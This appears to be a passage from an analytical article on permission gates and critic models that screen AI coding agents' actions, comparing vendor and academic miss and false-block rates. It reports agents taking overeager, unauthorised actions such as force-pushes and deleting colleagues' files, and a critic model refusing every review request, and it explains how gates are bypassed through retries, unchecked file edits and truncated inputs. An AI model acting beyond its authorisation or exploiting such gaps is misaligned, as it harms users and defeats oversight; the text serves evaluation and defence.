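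Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lets its critic read files, search them and list folders before it decides, because a command such as `python script.py` may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). The agent has to wait for the verdict, so Cursor wanted a small, fast model, and it runs the critic over the agent's existing connection to avoid an extra round trip. Lowering the reasoning setting did not always save time, because models sometimes struggled with the policy or the tool call and used more tokens to reach a worse answer. Cursor settled on a small model with enough reasoning to decide cleanly.

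A critic that can read a script still has to predict what the script will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a gate that runs each shell command before judging it. Caper saves the state of the agent's container (an isolated environment), cuts off the network and runs the command. It then gives the critic a short report of which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. Caper keeps the result if the critic approves and otherwise restores the saved state.

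The researchers tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but a harmless tool. Using one model as the critic throughout, they varied what it read:

| What the critic read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
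| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the critic the full dialogue reduced harm, but the critic also blocked more of the safe twins. Showing it the command's predicted effects didn't fix that, even though the model predicting them could use the files the command referred to. This suggests that a critic that opens files, as Cursor's does, could still be too cautious about hidden behaviour, although Wu and colleagues did not test Cursor's. Showing the critic the command's observed effects almost eliminated the false blocks.

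When the critic had the observed effects, it did better without the dialogue, with one task ending in harm instead of eight. These numbers are small and come from single runs, but they are consistent with Anthropic's finding that extra text can hurt. The benchmark also makes the dialogue less useful than usual, because no user in it wants the harmful effect. In the branch example, a critic needs the user's words to determine whether the deletion is wanted.

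Caper couldn't rehearse that deletion either. It blocks network access during the trial run because restoring a container can't undo effects outside it. The command would therefore fail to reach the shared server, and the report would show only an attempted connection.

For comments on code, the missing context is often the conversation. The first version of the Judge, Gitar's gate, read each comment in isolation, so a reply saying "Done" looked like noise even when a developer had just asked for a fix and the reply was useful. Gitar then gave the Judge the thread's history, recent comments and flags from the agent's work log.

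Gitar also simplified the Judge. At first, separate sub-agents looked for duplicates, filtered content and scored relevance, and finding out why a comment had disappeared meant searching through all three. Gitar replaced them with one agent, and later with a single structured call. In that call, the model receives the comment and its context and returns a decision in a fixed format, without using tools. Gitar reasoned that classifying a comment doesn't require exploration.

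Unlike Gitar, Cursor gave its critic tools, but the two companies had different problems. Gitar can collect a thread's history before it calls the model. Cursor's critic checks shell commands, where the relevant files depend on the command and one script may refer to another.

### After the verdict

When the Judge edits a comment instead of posting or dropping it, the model returns the replacement text in the same response. After an audit, Gitar told the Judge to edit only by deleting unwanted words, because rewriting had introduced errors.

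Permission gates usually refuse and give a reason. Codex passes the reviewer's explanation back to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must either switch to a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues found that the agent reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven, and the agent then found a safer path four times and stopped to ask three times.

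Claude Code also returns a reason, but in most sessions it is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". A fuller explanation can help the agent finish the job. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper's refusal cited the database's reduced size and the lack of a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

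YoloFS, another system that Wu and colleagues tested, lets each command run and then shows the agent what changed, so the agent has to decide whether to undo it. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. In total, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 7.8% with Caper, which has a separate critic judge the effects before they become permanent.

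In both Claude Code and Codex, the user can also select a blocked action and let the agent retry it, but the critic reviews the retry and may block it again. Codex's approval covers one retry of that exact action.

After a denial, the agent can try another way, but only up to a limit. Claude Code pauses auto mode after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total and asks the user to approve actions by hand. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

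Isolated classifier errors would rarely trigger these limits. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 acceptable actions on average, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Reaching a limit therefore suggests a persistent cause. The agent may keep attempting something it shouldn't, or the classifier may, for example, block every upload to a storage server because it lacks the information that the server belongs to the user's company. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this kind of context.

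An unattended session may have nobody to ask. Claude Code was originally designed to end such a session when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. Long jobs can therefore continue after a run of false blocks, but the limits no longer cap how many times an unattended agent can try.

### When the check itself fails

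Because Gitar's Judge fails open, a breakdown lets some duplicates, empty replies and internal references reach developers, but no useful comment disappears.

Claude Code fails closed, meaning it blocks actions when the classifier can't check them, so a breakdown can stop legitimate work. According to Anthropic's error guide, before version 2.1.216 an expired login token made every request to the classifier fail, and auto mode denied every action that needed the classifier's approval until the token was renewed.

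The choice makes sense for what each gate usually handles. A developer can ignore a poor comment, but a deleted database may be gone for good. A comment can do lasting damage, though, if it reveals a password. A gate that screens comments for trivial remarks and secrets could reasonably post a comment when the check for trivial remarks fails and hold it back when the check for secrets fails.

Agents also need to know whether the critic refused an action or failed to answer, because retrying makes sense after a timeout but not after a refusal. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Claude Code makes a similar distinction, and when Anthropic's servers run the check, it stops the turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, an interactive session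 can ask the user instead.

If the classifier is unavailable to review a subagent's final report, Claude Code makes an exception and delivers the report with a note that the main agent should verify the work. The subagent's actions have already run by then, so withholding the report would not undo them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An agent that can continue after a block can also try again, and each attempt gives the critic another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the critic misses a bad output with probability m, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it blocks all k attempts is (1 − m)^k, so the probability that at least one gets through is

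1 − (1 − m)^k

At the 7% miss rate from Apollo's synthetic attacks (m = 0.07), the probability that the gate misses at least one attempt is about 20% after three independent attempts, 52% after ten and 77% after twenty. The 7% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

However, repeated attempts are seldom independent, because the classifier receives much the same transcript each time. Whatever led it to block or allow an earlier attempt is usually still there. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent, and that would still be in the transcript on the next attempt.

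If the agent repeats exactly the same attempt, the formula gives an upper limit. Let M be the probability that the critic misses a particular bad output, and let m be the average of M over all bad outputs. If the critic's verdicts on the same output vary at random, the overall probability that a bad output gets through is the average of 1 − (1 − M)^k. This can't exceed 1 − (1 − m)^k, because each further attempt adds less than the one before. With an average miss rate of 7%, three attempts could give:

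- 7%, if the critic always misses 7% of bad outputs and always catches the rest
- 9.7%, if it misses a tenth of bad outputs 70% of the time and always catches the rest
- 20%, if it misses every bad output 7% of the time

Developers can find vulnerable outputs by running the critic on the same case several times. Gomes and McPeak call inconsistent verdicts "flapping", such as when the critic allows a case six times and blocks it four times. If that action were dangerous, an agent that tried it three times would get it through about 94% of the time. Cursor treats flapping as a sign that the policy or prompt is underspecified, and tightens it.

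In practice, an agent usually changes its next attempt after a denial. The new version is often safer and deserves to pass, but the agent may instead adapt to the gate, and then the probability that something bad gets through can exceed the formula's result. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer. A test of the overall risk has to let the agent respond to each denial and then check how the whole task ends, as Wu and colleagues did.

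## How often do deployed gates block, and how often are they wrong?

The share of actions a gate blocks depends on which actions count towards the total. Trębacz and colleagues give the clearest breakdown, in an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's own staff use Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent recovered from 4 of the denials without asking the user. The reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it judged, or 0.07% of all 10,000 actions.

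Without the reviewer, all 720 actions would have waited for a person. OpenAI says these actions include requests to run commands outside the sandbox, network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. A stricter sandbox would send more routine work to the reviewer, so the share it denies would probably fall even if it judged each action the same way.

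Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's critic blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, including blocks that the agent works around without involving the user. They also report that at least one block reaches the user in about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but they don't say what was blocking those actions, so we can't tell whether the critic caused the drop.

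For Claude Code, the closest figure comes from a test on 10,000 real tool calls, in which the gate blocked 0.4% of the calls that should have run. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May at Gusto, a software company, included a denial. The two figures are compatible. If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked and the blocks are independent, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Vorwerck treats Gusto's figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, but a classifier whose blocks were all wrong could produce the same figure.

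Comment filters block far more: about a quarter of drafts at ByteDance and probably about two thirds at Greptile.

### What a 99% approval rate measures

OpenAI measures usability by how often the reviewer approves requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues found a rate of 99.1% in a sample of internal Codex sessions from March 2026. If the users were always right, the reviewer's false-block rate would be 0.9%.

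Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of preference. The study applies this caution to systems that learn permissions from past decisions, and the same problem affects tests that use those decisions as reference labels.

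An approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, even with better labels. Suppose 1,000 actions reach a gate and 10 of them are dangerous. A gate that blocks exactly those 10 approves 99%, and so does one that blocks 10 harmless actions and lets all the dangerous ones through. The second gate is still right 98% of the time, and a gate that approved everything would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy hides the problem too. Auditors need to measure the miss rate and the false-block rate separately, on actions whose correct verdict is known.

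By this standard, any number of the seven denials and 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot could be wrong.

### The makers' own tests

Anthropic published separate rates for the two stages of auto mode's classifier in March 2026.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
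| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It collected these 52 cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a critic to catch too.

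Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked that the blocked calls behind the 0.4% figure were harmless. If it counted all of the roughly 40 blocks as mistakes, the true false-block rate is slightly lower.

OpenAI's tests report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denied. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. For planted instructions, recall was 99.3%, but that covers only three categories: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, according to a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but rechecking only the cases a gate missed will tend to favour the gate, because labelling errors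 among the cases it was credited with getting right go unnoticed.

On their third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it, so this is not a catch rate per action. If each run had three harmful steps and the verdicts were independent, a reviewer that caught only 66% of harmful steps would catch 96% of runs. Mistakenly denying a harmless step would also count as a catch.

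OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of these sets or a false-block rate on them. Its 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones, so we can't use these figures to rank the products. Cursor has a test set of 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, plus synthetic dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak publish neither a miss rate nor a false-block rate.

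### Newer results

Apollo Research's tests, in which Claude Code's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, pooled attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier with attacks it had never had access to. The obvious worry is that the improvement came mostly from the former. Anthropic gives enough information for a rough check. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, and the new one catches half of those but loses 2% of the earlier catches, the new miss rate on them would be

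0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the strengthened version. A classifier can miss less simply by blocking more, and without that rate it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came this way.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the auto mode result mainly reflects the models' own resistance to such instructions, not the gate. The Codex results depend more on its safeguards. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, but full access also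 removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

Two academic groups have measured much worse results. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly causes harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% when the same agent model ran without a gate, but the share of tasks completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the ungated agent ran in a different program, and the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of the model Anthropic ships. On their other benchmark, which hides harmful behaviour inside tools, auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe counterparts.

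In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on requests that mostly didn't state the limits of authorisation. Miss rates were 54% for Claude Code, 80% for Qwen Code and 93% for Codex, and false-block rates were 37%, 31% and 10% respectively. These figures date from November 2026 and cover recent versions of the products, so the low rates in the makers' tests don't hold for every kind of task.

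### How many blocks are correct?

A person who sees a gate block something wants to know whether the block was right. The answer depends on the base rate as well as on the two error rates. If π is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

precision of blocks = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 10 of 10,000 checked actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's March rates for both stages combined, the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of acceptable ones. On average, it would catch 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions and block about 40 of the 9,990 acceptable ones, so only about one in six of its roughly 48 blocks would be correct.

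The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Precision of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

Nobody has published the real base rate for permission gates. Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos 5.1 model found one class of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which would correspond to the table's first row or lower. But that figure covers only one class, is measured per completion, not per checked action, and leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

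With the classifier's first stage alone, the same 10,000 actions would produce about 850 false blocks and 9.3 correct ones, so only about 1% of blocks would be correct. The second stage lets through about one more dangerous action but removes more than 800 of the false blocks.

ByteDance's comment filter has a false-block rate of about 13%, some thirty times Anthropic's, yet about 70% of its blocks are correct because 43% of the comments it checks are wrong. When the outputs a gate should block are rare, its false-block rate must be extremely low for most of its blocks to be correct.

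### How much 52 examples can show

Anthropic's 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52. With so few cases, a gate could do noticeably better or worse by luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit a result. For an observed share p̂ among n cases, it runs between

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval. With p̂ = 9/52 and n = 52, the limits are 9.4% and 29.7%. So the March result is compatible with a gate that misses one overeager action in eleven, and also with one that misses nearly one in three.

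The other two rates are more certain. If Anthropic's percentages come from simple counts, 40 false blocks in 10,000 give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, and 57 misses in 1,000 synthetic leaks give 4.4% to 7.3%. The false-block rate is therefore the best measured of the three, while the rate of misses on real actions, which can do far more damage, is the worst measured. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% lowers the precision of blocks only from about 19% to 15%, but it more than triples the number of dangerous actions that go through, from 0.9 to 3.

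The true rate can be above zero even when a test finds no cases. The gate in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, which is compatible with a true false-block rate of up to 7%. In a stricter configuration it blocked 18 of 50. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts per model, which would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.5% if the attempts were independent. But they were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If the repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 5%.

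A classifier can also give different verdicts on the same action. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Anthropic's March results may also be an average over several runs that differed, because 6.6% of 52 actions is 3.4, which isn't a whole number.

All these intervals account only for random sampling error. They are valid if the test cases resemble the actions the gate will screen, and no formula can correct for dangerous actions that went unnoticed and so never entered Anthropic's set.

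### The gate and 1,053 people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the gate replaces. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. By August, Anthropic had evidence about how carefully people review actions.

Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions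 with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
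| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having people check whatever auto mode let through would have raised the number of commands caught in this study from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

The difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too big to be chance, and both sides judged the same commands, so the testers didn't just get harder ones. The study is good evidence that people clicking through routine prompts will approve a dangerous command most of the time. It is weaker evidence about developers at work, because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk. That probably made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands in this study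 were clearly dangerous, whereas the 17% miss rate came from actions that looked like reasonable attempts to help. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends on how auto mode handled those few and is less precise than 1,053 sessions would make it seem.

Anthropic reports no false-block rate for either side, and a gate that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The March tests make it unlikely that auto mode was blocking nearly everything, but they used different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

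Inattention seems to be much of the problem. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline could be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic has seen the same pattern among its users, who pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them.

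*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' file operations and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, for instance because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The August study measured whether commands got approved, and Anthropic also looked at whether harm occurred. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to data use. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

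Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. The manual figure is about 2.6 times the auto mode figure, so if monitoring flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would have been more common per session in auto mode. This is plausible because Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and a longer session has more opportunities to be flagged.

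Users also choose their mode. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks every call by hand. If many people do that, manual sessions will include more work that could cause production-level harm, and their rate of harm will be higher even if users review the calls well. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish that it is. Assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions would provide much stronger evidence.

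Now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default, many of the people exposed to its errors will never have chosen it.

### When is a block worth it?

Five false blocks for every correct one may sound like a failure, but whether it is depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, c_b the cost of blocking an acceptable action and c_m the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_b, and allowing has an expected cost of p·c_m. Blocking is cheaper when

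p > c_b / (c_b + c_m)

Suppose a false block delays the agent by two minutes while it tries something else. If the agent tries to delete a folder of build files, and a mistake would mean eight minutes of rebuilding, the gate should block only when the chance of harm, p, exceeds 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, and colleagues would lose 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of work from a mistake, the threshold is 2/(2 + 2,400), or about 0.08%. At a 5% chance of harm, the gate should allow the first command but block the second, because 5% is about sixty times the second threshold.

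By the same reasoning, the 8.3 correct blocks and 40 false ones in the one-in-six result are worthwhile as a group if a miss does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as a false block. For the shared branches, a miss does 1,200 times as much harm. Anthropic expects a false block in auto mode to lead to a single retry in most cases, since the agent usually finds another way, so a gate can be well worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong.

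Cursor applies an informal version of this rule by telling its critic to be lenient when the stakes are low and cautious when they are high. A hard deny amounts to treating c_m as so large that almost any suspicion justifies a block. Applying the rule literally would require accurate probabilities, so that about 5% of actions scored 0.05 are harmful, and critics don't necessarily provide them. In the strict configuration of *Parallax*, 14 of the 18 false blocks came from a small encoder that labelled ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. It had learned to recognise planted instructions in text, not to judge an agent's actions. No threshold could have separated those errors from real attacks with the same score.

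The harm from errors can also change with the number of blocks. If a gate asks a person instead of refusing, each unnecessary question leaves that person less attention for the next one, which makes them more likely to approve a dangerous action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that safety is highest when the gate asks about only some of the risky actions. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

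## What do gates let through that they should have stopped?

In most of the auto mode misses Anthropic examined, the critic recognised the danger but wrongly took the user's words as permission. In Anthropic's example, a user tells a coding agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent drafts a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The critic takes the request as permission to do this, and the command runs.

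Sometimes the user has approved a similar action before, and the classifier treats that approval as permission for the next one. Anthropic already instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic has tried rewording the instructions further, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. It doesn't say how many misses it examined. If they were the nine in its set of 52 real overeager actions, "most" could mean as few as five.

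### Actions that the critic never checks

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests with deliberately vague limits. The requests cover four tasks: deleting stale branches, cancelling stale jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting old files from online storage. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how direct the instruction is, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether the target is in a low-impact area or a high-impact one such as production. The most explicit wording for cancelling jobs names one job to cancel, while a vaguer one reads "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

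For each request, the researchers listed the targets the agent was allowed to change, based on the ticket number, the owner and the area. Claude Opus then checked each of the agent's actions against the list. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Opus on 44.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked | False-block rate |
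|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The 93 edits skipped the classifier because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. In AmPermBench, that folder also holds files recording which jobs, services and stored objects exist. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the record instead. Such edits account for 49 of the 78 misses in the storage task.

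The agent wasn't trying to evade the gate. The size of the gap depends on the simulation, because editing a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a real storage service. It could if a team keeps its infrastructure settings in project files that another program applies automatically. Wu and colleagues describe the same exemption in a later version of Claude Code, so the gap remained after the April test.

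Even on the 160 actions it checked, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block on this workload was almost no evidence of whether an action was authorised. The classifier seems to have reacted instead to how much a command would delete. It questioned commands that deleted several branches at once but rarely flagged one that deleted a single branch belonging to somebody else. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without it, a difference of four tasks in a single run of each.

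A critic can also miss part of an action it checks, because it can't judge text that the program has cut off. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, cut tool calls longer than 16 kilobytes to that length before passing them to the critic. Ten models that had caught every rule violation in the full versions then caught 65.2%. The test covered 20 long calls, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

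### Rules that nobody stated

Some of AmPermBench's requests say "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs". The labels still permit the agent to act only on the user's own jobs, although the request doesn't include that limit. Yang and colleagues investigated how much of the high miss rate comes from limits like this one, which appear in the labels but not in anything the critic reads.

They ran the 128 tasks in recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They counted an action as out of scope if it named any target missing from the permitted list. Claude Code's gate let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's let through 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's let through 78 of 84 (93%). Their false-block rates were 37%, 31% and 10%, respectively. Each gate judged only its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the three gates.

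A critic that can't distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones blocks the same share, b, of both. Its miss rate is then 1 − b and its false-block rate is b, so the two add up to 100% however strict it is. In these products they add up to 91% for Claude Code, 103% for Codex and 111% for Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues' significance tests also found no reliable difference, in any of the three products, between the shares of authorised and out-of-scope actions that were blocked.

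This is because 132 of the 143 actions labeled out-of-scope broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the gate approves. The reference answer allows deleting only the user's own files, but the user never stated that limit.

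Using a better model as the critic can't make up for a missing rule. When Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

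Giving the critic more context also did little to reduce missed actions. In tests of one checking procedure with ten model settings, the critic missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when given only the request and the tool calls. Adding tool outputs raised the figure to 62%, and adding each target's current owner and status brought it to 59%. False blocks did fall, from 25% to 16%. The effect varied by model. The full context cut Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%. Telling the critic that a file belongs to a colleague gives it no reason to block the file's deletion unless it is also told that colleagues' files are off limits.

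The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to the authentication component. The products' own critics judged the same recorded actions again:

| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
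|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The rates for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because the critics judged the actions afresh. The range for Codex covers two runs.)

The added sentence lowered both error rates because it gave the critics information they lacked, whereas changing the threshold would have lowered one rate and raised the other. Once the scope was stated, the extra context became useful too. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, adding tool outputs cut them to 2%, and adding the targets' attributes cut them to 1%. Tool outputs mattered most when a command cancelled a job by its identifier, because the command doesn't show who owns the job. Even with the scope stated, the critics missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without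 tool outputs and 4% with them.

Stating the scope in a sentence had an even bigger effect on the agents. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the scope stated, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code, from 34% to 99% in Codex and from 21% to 49% in Qwen Code. These are best-case results because the researchers wrote the sentences from the reference answers. They didn't test incomplete or wrong statements, which real users might write.

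Beno's main experiment suggests that it also helps to spell out limits in the gate's standing policy. Beno, who works for a company building such a gate, wrote 2,643 synthetic tool calls with the help of language models and used them to test critics that return a probability for each rule. All 23 models compared caught a larger share of violations when each rule's one-sentence definition was followed by examples of what it did and didn't cover. The gains ranged from 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Jev 1.14, one of the strongest models, went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

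Strong models kept these gains when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, so they weren't just matching words. But as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the added text contained boundaries that the labellers (models, in Beno's case) had used and the short definitions had left out. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving the critic the rules used to mark its answers.

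### Can a gate be wrong about an unstated rule?

It seems unfair to count a violation as the critic's error if nothing in its input indicated the rule. A careful person with the same transcript might also approve deleting a colleague's files. On this view, the 132 actions show a fault in the requests, and the remaining 11 are too few to estimate how often critics fail to apply a rule that is in their input.

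The objection is right about the critic but less convincing about the gate. Under a policy like Anthropic's, an agent can't treat a user's silence as permission. If the user hasn't said whose files to delete and the agent picks a colleague's, the agent has made that choice on its own, and the gate should stop it. But the same reasoning would also stop the agent from deleting the user's own files under the same vague request. A gate can get both cases right if it can prompt the user with a question like "Only your own files, or everyone's?", but if it can only allow or block, it has to get one of them wrong.

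These cases are failures of the permission system, even where the critic made no error of judgement. A stronger critic won't fix a missing rule, but asking the user or adding the rule to a standing policy might. Yang and colleagues recommend both but didn't measure how often a gate would need to ask or how much autonomy the agent would keep.

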